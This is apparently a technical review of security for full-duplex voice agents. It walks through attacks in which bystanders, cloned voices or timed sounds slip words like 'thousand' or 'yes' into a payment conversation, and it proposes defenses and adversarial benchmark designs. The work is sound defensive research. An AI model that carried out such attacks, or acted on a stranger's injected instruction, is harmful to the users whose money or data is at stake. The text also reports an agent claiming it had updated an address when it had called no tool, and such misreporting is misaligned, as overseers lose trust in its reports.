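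A rule that penalizes waiting more as a silence lengthens suits a bus information line better than a payment service. With the settings from the live test, the probability needed for a reply falls from 0.96 after 200 ms to 0.80 after 1.25 seconds, and keeps falling. A caller can repeat a question about a bus, but a payment agent with the same rule would eventually treat any long silence as permission to proceed.

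### Why a higher threshold doesn't stop an attacker

The cost rule gives good results only if p is accurate for the sounds the agent hears, and an attacker can choose sounds for which it isn't. Raux and Eskenazi assumed that any speech their system detected came from the caller. They called this a first approximation because it ignored background noise, but it also ignores the possibility that someone else is speaking.

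If a bystander says "that's all" while the user pauses after "fifty", and the agent attributes those words to the user, its estimate that the user has finished might jump to 0.995. It would then pay at once, even with the 0.99 threshold. Raising C_cut to 999 would raise the threshold to 0.999. The attacker would then need a more convincing ending, but every honest user would wait about 3.5 seconds after an ordinary request. A television can keep the estimate so low that the agent never replies. An attacker with white-box access may not need audible speech, since Shamsaie and Modarressi steered and muted an agent with changes meant to be inaudible.

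Even with a perfect estimate of p, an agent could know that the user has stopped talking and still not know who said "thousand", or whether the user heard the fee before saying "yes".

### Separating the floor from authority

The main principle of a resistant policy is that taking the floor, which means getting the agent to stop and listen, must not confer authority to act. Xu and colleagues partly make this separation when they distinguish the end of speech from commitment. The policy developed here goes further by using different evidence to decide who has the floor and who has authority. The agent can decide about the floor quickly, using the cost rule and accepting some mistakes. Deciding about authority is slower and must involve checking who gave the instruction, whether it was complete and what the person had heard when they gave it.

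The closest working example controls an agent's memory. *DuplexLedger* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether full-duplex models remember the right facts when users pause, interrupt, murmur acknowledgements or talk to someone else. Existing models did badly. PersonaPlex, for instance, adopted 80% of the irrelevant details planted as distractors.

Their remedy, ACT-Mem, treats each remark like a database transaction:

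1. A small model estimates whether the remark was meant for the agent, whether it was complete, and whether it adds or changes a fact.
2. The software multiplies these estimates together, along with the model's confidence. One low value is therefore enough to sink the total.
3. If the result reaches 0.35, the fact enters memory. Remarks that are incomplete or meant for someone else are rejected, and doubtful ones stay out of use.
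4. A newer value replaces an older one only if the remark counts as an update. The old value stays in the log, marked as superseded.

The gains were small. With ACT-Mem, the agent correctly answered 8.7% of questions about updated facts, up from 4.1%. Without the check on who the remark was meant for, the agent adopted 17.4% of distractors, compared with 11.4% for the full system. The agent also became slower to stop for interruptions, taking a median of 1.34 seconds, up from 1.12, and after interruptions its accuracy on updated facts fell slightly.

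The speech was synthetic and included no attacks. This matters because a hostile command is usually complete and meant for the agent, so it could score highly on both measures. A payment agent would need to verify the speaker's identity separately and use a threshold much higher than 0.35.

### Six rules and the evidence for them

The failures described so far suggest six rules. No published study appears to test all six, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

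| Rule | Status | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Reply quickly but delay consequential actions | Tested for speed and accuracy, without an attacker | Slower actions and slightly more errors |
| Let anyone stop the agent, but only the user instruct it | Researchers have tested speaker checks, but not the whole rule | Anyone nearby can silence the agent |
| Confirm amounts and recipients through a channel the attacker doesn't share | Proposed | An extra step and a second device |
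| Count only heard speech as said | Developers have tools for it, but no test against an attacker | Repetition |
| Keep safety checks running through interruptions | Proposed | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Cap the length of turns | Tested only as a limit on a model's output | Harder on people who speak slowly |

### Reply quickly, act later

In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) sorted an agent's tools by hand into those that only read information and those that change something. A read-only call, such as a contact search, can run while the user is still talking. A call that changes something waits in a queue, where the model can edit or delete it, until a "commit point". This comes when the user's request has ended and the model has moved on to a new call or paused, which indicates that its edits are finished. The idea comes from computer processors,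 which hold back writes to memory until it is certain that an instruction should run.

The design was faster than an agent that waited for the whole request before starting work. With OpenAI's realtime model, the average delay on personal-assistant tasks fell from 7.6 to 4.4 seconds, and accuracy fell from 54.9% to 53.2%. After training designed for this way of working, two small open models lost up to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Without that training, one of them dropped from 65.6% to 14.3% on the same tasks.

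Hooper and colleagues simulated the user's words arriving as text. Their commit point still depends on a signal that the user has finished, so an attacker who ends the turn early also brings the commit point forward. A payment should require both the end of the turn and at least one other condition.

Some read-only calls also need the slower treatment. Reading a calendar aloud changes nothing, but a stranger in the room may have asked for it.

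Other research instead favors acting before the turn ends. *Heard Enough to Act* (2026) argues for choosing a tool and filling in its details as soon as the audio contains everything the call needs, because waiting for the end of the turn can add seconds. "Pay Anna fifty" contains everything a payment needs. The paper notes that earlier research on understanding speech before it ends never tied the idea to an irreversible action. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that reasons and calls tools while it listens. The agent is instructed to let the user's final words override any earlier interpretation, including when they cancel it. This instruction is sensible, but it can't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

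### Let anyone stop the agent, but only the user instruct it

The agent can accept a request to stop from any voice, because a mistaken stop is usually easy to repair. It should then fall silent and hold any pending action rather than cancel it. Cancelling is itself an instruction, and a bystander could use it to block a booking that the caller wants.

This makes the agent more deferential than people are. In *Continue, Adapt, or Yield*, Lu and colleagues compared PersonaPlex's reactions to overlapping speech with those of the people in the original recordings, which were of unscripted English conversations.

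| What the listener did | Reaction | People | PersonaPlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to take the floor (61 cases) | Yielded | 39% | 51% |
| | Adapted but kept talking | 46% | 33% |
| | Continued unchanged | 15% | 16% |
| Offered help, such as a missing word (66 cases) | Yielded | 9% | 23% |
| | Adapted but kept talking | 68% | 35% |
| | Continued unchanged | 23% | 42% |

People most often answered or acknowledged an interruption while continuing to speak. An agent that stops for every voice will therefore feel jumpier than a human partner, and a bystander can silence it at will. People adapted even more often to offers of help, although that rate may be somewhat inflated because reviewers could see the speaker's reaction when judging the listener's intent.

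An agent can also adapt to an interruption while it keeps talking, and a rule that only chooses between stopping and continuing misses this risk. If the agent is reading back "fifty to Anna" and a bystander says "fifty thousand", it might accept the correction without giving up its turn. The authority rule has to apply here too, so the agent may acknowledge what the bystander says but should leave the pending payment as the user set it.

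The second half of the rule depends on knowing who is speaking and to whom. *MP-Bench* (2026) tested voice agents in group conversations, including games in which each player speaks in turn. In the games, nearly all the agents did no better than chance at deciding when to speak and when to stay silent. A text model that received a transcript with speaker labels was almost perfect, so the task is solvable if the agent has reliable labels, which an attacker would try to corrupt.

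### Confirm the details somewhere else

A spoken "yes" is weak evidence that the user approved, because the Echo accepted one from its own loudspeaker. For payments and similar actions, the agent should send the amount and recipient to a screen the attacker doesn't control, such as the user's phone, and wait for approval there. The screen should show the values in the pending request rather than a summary written by the model, which can repeat the model's mistake or leave out what the attacker changed.

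Agents have trouble with spoken amounts even when nobody interferes. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, a simulated carrier said "eighteen thousand… no, eighteen thousand five hundred" in 13 calls to each agent. Some of the agents' replies showed which amount they had understood.

| Agent | Transcripts that included "five hundred" | Replies showing 18,500 | Replies showing 18,000 |
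|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat | 2 of 13 | 1 | 7 |
| LiveKit | 4 of 13 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-Live | 13 of 13 | 7 | 0 |

With Pipecat and LiveKit, the correction usually didn't reach the language model, so having the model wait longer wouldn't have helped. A screen showing 18,000 would have given the carrier a chance to object.

On-screen confirmation interrupts a hands-free conversation, which is awkward for a driver and may exclude someone who can't read a screen. People also tend to approve prompts without reading them if they see too many, so developers should reserve this step for actions that are hard to reverse. It offers no protection if the attacker is holding the phone.

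### Heard speech, refusals and long turns

The remaining rules cover what the agent carries from one turn to the next. The agent should treat its words as said only if the user heard them, so it should delete unplayed words from the conversation history and repeat any warning that another sound may have covered. It should accept a "yes" as the answer to a question only if the whole question played first. As a result, users will sometimes hear the same information, such as a fee, twice.

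Roh and colleagues concluded from their interruption attacks that developers should test safety at different stages of a full-duplex conversation. No published work appears to test a guard built for this purpose. A reasonable design would recheck the whole request whenever the user adds to it, which would help when the harmful part comes after a pause. It would also check the agent's own words while it speaks. If the user interrupts a refusal, it would stay in force until they ask for something different. Such a guard would probably refuse more harmless requests, as happened with the defensive instruction that Feng and colleagues tested.

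Caps on turn length limit how long an attacker can hold a turn open or keep an agent talking. The clock should run from the start of the turn, since background speech can keep resetting a silence timer. When a user's turn reaches the cap, the agent should ask whether they have finished and never treat reaching the cap as consent. Software outside the model can enforce the limit. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a similar fallback, in which simple rules insert the tokens that start or end the agent's turn when the model mishandles a turn change.

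### The payment example under all six rules

Suppose a bystander tries twice to interfere with the payment. The agent uses the 0.80 threshold for speaking and a separate check for the payment.

| Time after "fifty" | What happens | What the agent does | State of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The user pauses | Listens | 50 to Anna, on hold |
| 300 ms | A bystander says "thousand" | Rejects the voice and keeps listening | 50 to Anna, on hold |
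| 693 ms | The user is still silent | Starts to say "One moment" | 50 to Anna, on hold |
| 700 ms | The user says "no, fifteen" | Stops talking | On hold while the user speaks |
| 1.5 s | The user finishes | Listens | 15 to Anna, on hold |
| 2.2 s | The user is still silent | Asks the user to approve the payment by phone | 15 to Anna, awaiting approval |
| 4 s | The bystander says "yes" | Finishes its sentence | 15 to Anna, awaiting approval |
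| 6 s | The user approves on the phone | Reports success once the bank confirms | 15 sent |

The agent still spoke too early at 693 ms, but the only consequence was half a word of "One moment".

If the speaker check fails at 300 ms, the pending amount becomes fifty thousand, and the user's correction might change it to fifteen or fifteen thousand. The phone would show the resulting amount. The user's attention is then the last defence, which is a good reason to display the amount prominently and to set a spending limit outside the agent. The bystander can also delay the payment indefinitely by repeating "stop". The policy allows this because a delay does less harm than a payment to the wrong person.

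### How well do the components work?

**Voice activity detection tuned to one speaker** was in use in Alibaba's customer service by 2022, according to Lu and colleagues' survey of full-duplex systems. *FireRedChat* describes a modern version, in which a speaker-recognition model turns a sample of the user's voice into a set of numbers, and the detector combines these with each new slice of audio to decide whether that person is speaking. Its developers trained it on mixtures in which the other voice was at most as loud as the user's, so its training didn't cover a louder attacker.

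Zolkepli reached a similar result by filtering the sound before it reached an ordinary detector. In real recordings, when only someone other than the caller was talking, LiveKit's detector registered the start of speech 5.09 times a minute without a filter and 0.13 times with one. But with the filter, the detector missed 5.2% of the speech of callers who were alone, mostly in the first seconds.

The filter is weakest at the start of a call, before it has a sample of the caller's voice. Zolkepli's "voicebot mode" gives the filter a decoy voice that belongs to nobody on the call, so it blocks everyone until it has found the caller. This cut false interruptions from 1.02 to 0.78 per minute of the agent's speech. But in a small test, callers who spoke within the first second lost a quarter of the loud parts of that turn. Supplying a recording of the user's voice in advance helps only partly.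 An earlier version of the filter removed 23% of the first three seconds of callers' speech when it started without a voice sample and 17% when it started with one.

A security design must also specify what happens when the filter is late. Zolkepli's software lets late audio through unfiltered, which keeps the conversation moving. In one test on a single call, 33% of the audio went through unfiltered, and 126 words spoken by other people reached the speech recogniser. Waiting longer for the filter solved this but added a 90 ms delay. An agent could reasonably use unfiltered audio to carry on a conversation, but it shouldn't follow instructions from that audio.

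**Classifiers that separate backchannels from interruptions** are fast enough for live use. LiveKit reports that its model typically needs 216 ms of sound to recognise an interruption. Accuracy varies with the test. Xu and colleagues cite one classifier that averaged about 96% on its developers' test set, and another that scored 0.826 out of 1 at recognising barge-in on real calls to an automated phone line. These classifiers judge whether a sound is an attempt to take the turn, not who made it, so they would probably accept a bystander's genuine interruption. That is acceptable under this policy because an interruption only makes the agent pause.

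**Explicit turn decisions** make the policy enforceable and easier to audit. A developer could extend the rules that Chen and colleagues use to block illegal tokens, so that the payment token stays illegal until the authority check passes. Nobody appears to have tried this. Such rules don't ensure that a legal choice is wise, so they would still depend on the evidence behind the authority check. ACT-Mem's log, which keeps the source, supposed speaker and confidence for each stored fact, is a good model for recording that evidence.

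**Real-time filters for malicious speech** perform well, according to their developers. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds a small classifier to OpenAI's Whisper recogniser. It classifies a clip in 90 to 120 ms on a mid-range graphics processor, without waiting for a transcript. In testing, it missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones.

Even at that false alarm rate, about 60% of the alarms would be false if 1 clip in 1,000 were malicious. The actors recorded the clips in English in studios, and Ranjan and colleagues haven't measured how well the model works over telephone lines or in echoing rooms.

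Its errors occurred on the kinds of audio that turn-taking attacks would use. Four of the seven missed clips contained heavy background noise, and two lasted less than two seconds. The false alarm involved two people talking at once. Short sounds are hard to catch because the classifier averages 1,500 slices of a 30-second window, and a half-second insertion fills only 25 of them. The words "thousand" and "yes" also aren't malicious in themselves. A filter like this may catch a spoken order to reveal a password, but it can't replace a check on who is speaking.

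### Delay, shared devices and cloned voices

The added delay mainly affects actions, and the agent can fill it by speaking. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* lets developers write a holding message for each tool, long enough to cover the usual wait. The message must not promise too much. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes training that penalises a model for claiming success before a task is complete. Avoiding such claims matters more when the task is waiting for approval. For a light switch or a timer, the procedure is unnecessary and the agent should act immediately.

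Shared devices are a harder problem because "the user" may be a family. Permissions should then depend on the action, so that anyone in the kitchen can set a timer but only the account holder can send money. The agent also has to judge when a remark calls for a response. Lee and colleagues' training improved how models handle a second speaker, but they leave whether and when to speak in a live group conversation to future research.

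A good voice clone defeats any check that relies on how the user sounds. A filter that rejects synthetic speech could also lock out people who depend on it. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) describes a system that repairs stuttered speech in real time and plays the result in a clone of the speaker's own voice. A speaker check could lock out its users too, since seven of the 23 people in the study felt that the voice lacked warmth and didn't fully resemble the original speaker. For payments, approval on a separate device is a better safeguard than either filter because it works for these users and still blocks an attacker who has cloned someone's voice.

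### A bystander with an urgent warning

An agent that ignores every voice except the user's would do harm if a stranger correctly shouted "Don't pay, it's a scam!" Under this policy, the agent instead stops, holds the payment and tells the user that someone has objected, so the user can weigh the warning. Someone lying could use this to delay the payment, but not to redirect it.

The agent has to detect the warning first. PersonaPlex carried on unchanged after 42% of helpful contributions, and a filter tuned to one voice would remove the warning. Developers could run two detectors. One would react to any voice but could only stop the agent, and the other would pass on only the user's speech as instructions. This would bring back many of the false stops that speaker filters prevent, so it may be worth using only while a consequential action is pending.

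### People who stutter or pause for long

The cost rule can lead an agent to interrupt some people more than others, even when no one intends it. In the earlier calculation, pauses within a turn averaged 500 ms and a threshold of 0.80 meant replying after 693 ms, so the agent would cut in on 25% of those pauses. For someone whose pauses average 1.5 seconds, the same agent would cut in on 63%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowers the figures to 1% and 22% but widens the ratio between them.

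Real systems have shown such gaps. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) reports that a voice assistant cut off people who stutter 23.8% of the time, against a target of 3% for the general population. Newer models can also misunderstand such speech even after hearing all of it. *VocalBench-DF* (2025) tested 22 speech models on disfluent speech, including patterns associated with Parkinson's disease, and found that performance fell substantially.

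Better prediction can give people more time without slowing every reply. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) combines a model that processes the words with one that processes the audio. When both indicate that the user has finished, the robot can answer after half a second. When they don't, it waits for up to three seconds. Some people need longer, so users should be able to change the limit, and the agent could learn a regular user's typical pauses.

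Delaying consequential actions helps these users most, because a premature reply is then only a nuisance. Other parts of the policy work against them. A cap on turn length will cut off slow speakers first, and Zolkepli's filter tends to remove some speech when a caller resumes after several seconds of silence. An approval screen that times out quickly would also disadvantage these users.

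## How should turn-taking be tested against an attacker?

Most published benchmarks for voice agents don't show whether a developer's rules for resisting attack work, because nobody in them is trying to mislead the agent. A good score shows only that the agent copes with ordinary conversation. Some benchmarks do include useful scenarios, such as a stranger talking near the microphone.

### What existing benchmarks measure

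Many later benchmarks build on Full-Duplex-Bench or compare themselves with it. Version 1 tests pauses, backchannels, turn changes and interruptions separately. Version 1.5 focuses on overlapping sound, and *TurnNat* (2026) lists the kinds it covers as interruptions, backchannels, side conversations and ambient speech. Version 2 uses an automated examiner to run longer conversations, some with corrections. Version 3 is Lin and colleagues' test of tool calls with hesitant speakers.

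*FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) simulates hurried users who interrupt often, sometimes with added noise. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes the HumDial challenge, a competition that used conversations recorded by professional actors.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent takes the right action and then whether its later behaviour fits that action. The similarly named *DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) generally requires acceptable timing and content in the same trial. *τ-Voice* (Ray and colleagues) compares the final state of a customer database with the correct one.

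The scores for version 1 of Full-Duplex-Bench come from Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2*.

| Benchmark | Conditions | Metric | Best recent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Duplex-Bench v1 | Pauses, backchannels, turn changes, interruptions | Whether and how fast the agent takes the floor | Turn changes 100%, interruptions 100%, pauses 91.2% |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v3 | 100 recorded requests with hesitations and corrections | Correct tool calls | 60% of tasks |
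| FD-Bench | 293 conversations with about 1,200 interruptions | Replies, stops and reactions to noise | Stopped for 83.1% of interruptions without noise |
| HumDial | Interruptions, pauses, backchannels, third-party speech | Weighted score for behaviour and speed | 76.6 out of 100 |
| DuplexAct | 4,691 cases covering 8 actions | Immediate action, then follow-through | Stopping: 100% on both |
| DuplexAct-Bench | 1,290 trials covering 6 behaviours | Timing and content together | Handling interruptions: 47.6% |
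| τ-Voice | 278 customer service tasks | Final database state | 51% with clean audio, 38% with realistic audio |

One model can score best at responding to finished turns while another scores best at waiting through pauses. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues, Moshi took the floor after every finished turn but also during every pause. MiniCPM-o 4.5 waited through 91.2% of pauses but took the floor after only 75.6% of finished turns.

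HumDial's total score is a poor measure of security. Handling interruptions counts for 40%, rejecting speech that needs no answer for 40%, and speed for 20%, so a ten-point gain in speed cancels a five-point loss in rejection. That weighting may be reasonable for comparing conversational products, but replying faster doesn't make an agent that obeys strangers any more secure.

One DuplexAct measure comes closer to testing for injected instructions. When an agent has stayed silent through irrelevant speech, Dong and colleagues check whether its later answer leaves that speech out. GPT-Realtime-2.1 stayed silent in 93.5% of cases and passed the later check in 73.8% of those, so it got both right about 69% of the time. An agent that stays silent while a stranger speaks may therefore still act on what the stranger said.

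### The right timing depends on what the speaker wants

Most benchmarks reward an agent for replying promptly after the user finishes a turn, and penalise it for staying silent then or for speaking before the turn ends. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) argue in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* that neither silence nor early speech is in itself a mistake. A rhetorical question usually needs no answer, and someone searching for a word may welcome help before finishing the sentence.

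The TACT benchmark has 9,728 episodes, mostly from recorded human conversations. Annotators and a language model estimated what the speaker wanted in each one. The six options were to get a quick answer, get a considered answer, have a rhetorical question go unanswered, keep the floor, get a contribution such as a backchannel, or abandon the turn.

People replied within a second in 78% of episodes when the speaker wanted a quick answer, but in only 7% when the question was rhetorical. Moshi replied that quickly in 95% to 97% of episodes in both cases.

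The timing score for one episode has this form:

score = 1 − ∫ w(t) × (P(t) − R(t))² dt / ∫ w(t) dt

P(t) is the probability that a person would have started to reply by time t. R(t) is 0 until the agent replies and 1 afterwards, and w(t) is the weight given to time t. If the speaker's intent is uncertain, P(t) averages over the possible intents.

In the human data, the probability of no reply was 5% when the speaker wanted a quick answer and 85% for a rhetorical question. By the end of the five-second window, P is therefore about 0.95 in one case and 0.15 in the other, which gives these squared errors at that moment:

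| What the speaker wanted | Agent has replied | Agent is still silent |
|---|---|---|
| A quick answer | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| No answer to a rhetorical question | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The same silence is badly wrong in one row and nearly ideal in the other. The best of 11 systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47 overall, compared with 0.86 for people. TACT's scores correlated better with human judgements (0.81) than the older style of scoring did (0.46).

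A test against attackers needs this kind of conditional scoring, but it has to specify who is speaking and what that person may authorise, as well as what they intend. TACT has no category for a speaker who wants to deceive the agent. A bystander who says "yes" to a payment wants a quick response, so TACT's timing score could reward the agent for giving one.

### Hostile callers who wait their turn

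In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) built simulated agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics company, and had a language model call them with a harmful goal. The caller adjusted its approach after each reply and had up to ten turns to succeed. GPT-4o then judged from a transcript whether the caller had succeeded.

The table gives the range of attack success rates across seven models.

| Caller's goal | Agent could read customer records | Agent could only query the database |
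|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Obtain private information | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
| Gain extra privileges | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Plant false instructions | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Waste the agent's time | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

In these tests, restricting what the agent could see in the database stopped the first two kinds of attack, whatever the caller said. Database access is therefore worth fixing before tuning how the agent converses.

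Aegis doesn't test turn-taking, because its caller and agent simply alternated, with no interruptions and no one else joining in. In DuplexJail, Roh and colleagues varied when hostile speech arrived and included trials without it, but they measured what the models said rather than what an agent did. A fuller test would give Aegis's callers control over timing and, as τ-Voice does, check the result in a database.

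### Designing the trials

The payment example, in which the user changes "fifty" to "fifteen" after a pause, can serve as the basic scenario. The agent asks for confirmation and then pays through a simulated bank, which the tester resets before each trial. Another source adds a sound during the exchange.

| What varies | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Arrival time | During the request, in the pause, just after the user's turn, during the agent's question, just after it, while the payment is pending |
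| Speaker | The user, another person, a clone of the user's voice, a recording of the agent |
| Overlap with other speech | None, partial, complete |
| Loudness compared with the user | 20 decibels quieter, 10 quieter, equal, 10 louder |
| Content | A harmless remark, "stop", a new amount, "yes" |
| Consequence | A spoken reply, disclosure of private information, a reversible change, a payment |

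The louder setting matters because developers have mostly tested speaker filters with voices no louder than the user's. These settings give 4,608 combinations, although some are impossible, such as a sound that plays during a silent pause and also overlaps other speech. Running each combination 300 times would take nearly 1.4 million trials. A practical test could sample combinations at random and then concentrate on those where attacks succeed.

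Each attack needs three controls: no added sound, the same words at a different time, and harmless words at the same time. Suppose the wrong payment goes through in 12% of attack trials, 2% of trials with no added sound, 9% with the same words at a different time, and 4% with harmless words at the same time. The attack adds ten percentage points to the ordinary error rate, but only three of them come from playing the words at that moment rather than the other. Harmless words at the same time add only two points, which suggests that the content accounts for most of the effect.

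The tester should also pair each bystander's instruction with the same instruction from the user. "No, fifteen" should change the payment when the user says it but not when a bystander does, and the agent should get credit only if it handles both correctly. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) describes a similar benchmark called ECHO, which keeps the overlapping words the same but changes the conversation before them. ECHO requires the right decision in both versions, so an agent that always stops can't pass.

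Controlling when a sound reaches the agent is harder than it looks. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted three of its seven systems after receiving three seconds of the system's speech. Because audio arrives faster than it plays, the interruption came only 0.4 to 0.8 seconds into the reply. Testers should therefore report both when each sound was scheduled to play and when it reached the agent.

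Timing results also depend on which clock is used. In InteractionBench, He and colleagues scored GPT-Live's overall timing at 86% when they measured from the user's side of the connection, but at 56% by the server's clock, which removed a delay of about 1.5 seconds. The model waited through 23 of 30 pauses as measured from the user's side, but spoke during 28 of them by the server's clock. Measuring from the user's side shows what a person would hear, while the server's clock is better for working out what the agent had heard when it decided to speak.

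### Measuring the damage

The main outcome should be the share of trials in which the agent takes an action its user didn't authorise. The tester should check this in the bank's records, since an agent can describe an action that never happened. In one τ-Voice call, an agent told the customer it had updated a shipping address, but it hadn't called any tool.

Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 evaluations verified an external record or the actions the software carried out. Only two of the 26 evaluations that covered conversations with several people did so.

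Testers should count lost corrections separately. They can have the user make a correction in every trial and record how often the final payment doesn't reflect it, with and without an attack. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) offers suitable scenarios, in which cooperative users withdraw a request, change its priority or add a task while the agent is working. A test against attackers would add a noise or a second voice as the user makes the change.

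Testers should measure how long the agent takes to stop both speaking and acting. Both measurements start when the user begins to say "stop". The first ends when the loudspeaker falls silent, and the second, in the case of a payment, ends when the bank confirms the cancellation. If the payment can no longer be cancelled, the trial counts as a failure, and testers should report it separately because the average stopping time would leave it out.

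Finally, the tester has to run ordinary conversations with the defence switched on and off. These should include people who stutter or pause for a long time, and people with background noise or a family member helping them. The tester should report how many tasks the agent completes, how often it stops unnecessarily, how many harmless requests it refuses and how much longer users wait.

### Attackers who adapt, and real rooms

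A defence may work only because the attacker doesn't know about it. One detector of AudioHijack's altered recordings caught far fewer of them once the attacker had adapted. The tester should therefore tell the attacking team how the defence works and let them practise against it. For example, if the agent filters out voices other than the user's, the team might try cloning the user's voice or playing their audio more loudly.

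The attacking team should include human callers as well as automated ones. In Aegis, human callers got past identity checks more often than the automated caller, while results for the other attack goals were mixed. A report should state how many practice attempts the team had, because a defence that withstands ten attempts may fail after ten thousand.

Some trials must also take place over the air, with the agent on its normal device and echo cancellation switched on. AudioJailbreak's success, for instance, depended heavily on distance and on preparing the sounds for room echo. The attacking team should be able to adapt to the room, or the defence may look strong only because the attack was poorly prepared. Using several rooms, distances and positions would show whether the result depends on one particular setup.

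### How many trials are enough?

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials without a success | Success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
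| 6,000 | 0.05% |

Aegis's description implies about 50 attempts per model for each goal. With so few attempts, an observed success rate of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.8% from sampling error alone. The exact number of attempts is uncertain because some published rates, such as 10.4%, don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 50. Reports should give counts as well as percentages.

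Even a low success rate also becomes a problem when an attacker can try more than once. If an attack works 2% of the time at each of 20 independent timings, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. At 1%, the rate that 300 trials without a success can't rule out, the chance is still 18%. Keeping the chance below 1% over 20 attempts requires a rate per attempt below about 0.05%, and demonstrating that takes roughly 6,000 trials without a success.

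Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. Replaying ten recordings 30 times each gives 300 trials, but the tester may learn little more from them than from the original ten. If outcomes for the same recording have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction reduces the 300 trials to the equivalent of 77, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to about 3.8%. Adding speakers and wordings is therefore better than adding replays. Correlation can also make repeated attacks less effective, because trying 20 timings is no better than trying one if they all succeed or fail together.

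Showing that timing matters takes more trials than many benchmarks have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% success rate and a 2% rate in the control, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 590 independent trials in each condition. InteractionBench has only 10 to 30 items per scenario. It reports scores between 68% and 76% for its top four systems on spoken tasks and acknowledges that it couldn't rank them.

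Searching for the best timing will also exaggerate how often that timing works. If 20 timings each have a true success rate of 2% and the tester tries each one 50 times, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will succeed in 6% or more of its trials by luck. The attacking team should choose its timing in practice runs, and the tester should then measure the success rate in fresh trials.

### Weak models can look safe

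An agent can resist attacks simply because it rarely responds to anything. In FD-Bench's noisy conditions, noise interrupted Freeze-Omni in 4% to 7% of opportunities, compared with 38% to 48% for Moshi. Peng and colleagues suggest that a strict voice detector helped Freeze-Omni, but the model also answered only 10% to 15% of ordinary questions, compared with about 60% for Moshi.

In TACT, a program that never spoke scored only 0.18 overall, but its score of 0.42 for handling pauses was slightly above PersonaPlex's 0.40. DuplexAct-Bench's test of staying silent can also reward a system for never speaking, because Xing and colleagues score it by silence alone. Freeze-Omni led one version of that test with 88.8%, but it handled only 9.9% of interruptions correctly.

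Some agents pass a test because their design prevents the error being tested. InteractionBench's cascaded agent stayed quiet in all ten tests of restraint because it couldn't speak during a user's turn. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* attributes some of a turn-based model's good results to never making tool calls early. Such designs help in the cases tested, but passing this way doesn't show that an agent can judge whether a request is complete or who made it.

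Repeating a bystander's instruction in the user's voice helps expose weak models. Suppose one agent follows 90% of its user's corrections and 9% of a bystander's, while another follows 10% and 5%. The second agent has the lower attack success rate, but it follows the bystander half as often as its user, while the first does so only a tenth as often. A report should give both rates for each agent.

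### Judges and transcripts can hide the attack

Language models are useful for judging whether a reply makes sense, but using them also introduces errors. In InteractionBench, a rule kept very short replies from reaching the judge, so five correct answers from GPT-Live, such as "Twelve", initially counted as failures. The same kind of rule could miss an agent's one-word agreement to a payment. InteractionBench also corrected a transcript in which the speech recogniser had turned a whispered "six" into "sex".

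A judge's small error rates matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failures. The reported success rate would be about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged trials would be false. People should check every apparent success and a random sample of the rest. Negi and colleagues report that a judge's reliability varies with what it is scoring, so a judge that agrees with people on one measure may not be reliable on another.

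A plain transcript may not contain evidence of an attack. "Shall I pay Anna fifty? Yes" looks the same whether the user or a bystander answered, and it can look the same if the "yes" came before the agent had finished the question. A human reviewer with only that text would be no more likely than a language model to spot the attack.

Editing the audio can also destroy evidence about timing. For five systems, He and colleagues shortened long silences in their recordings of extended conversations and didn't keep the originals. Their scores for those conversations ignored timing, so they weren't affected, but nobody can now use the recordings to measure how long the agents waited. Testers should keep the user, the attacker and the agent on separate, unedited tracks with a shared clock. They should also log when each sound reached the agent, how much of each reply had played, and when every tool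 call started and finished.
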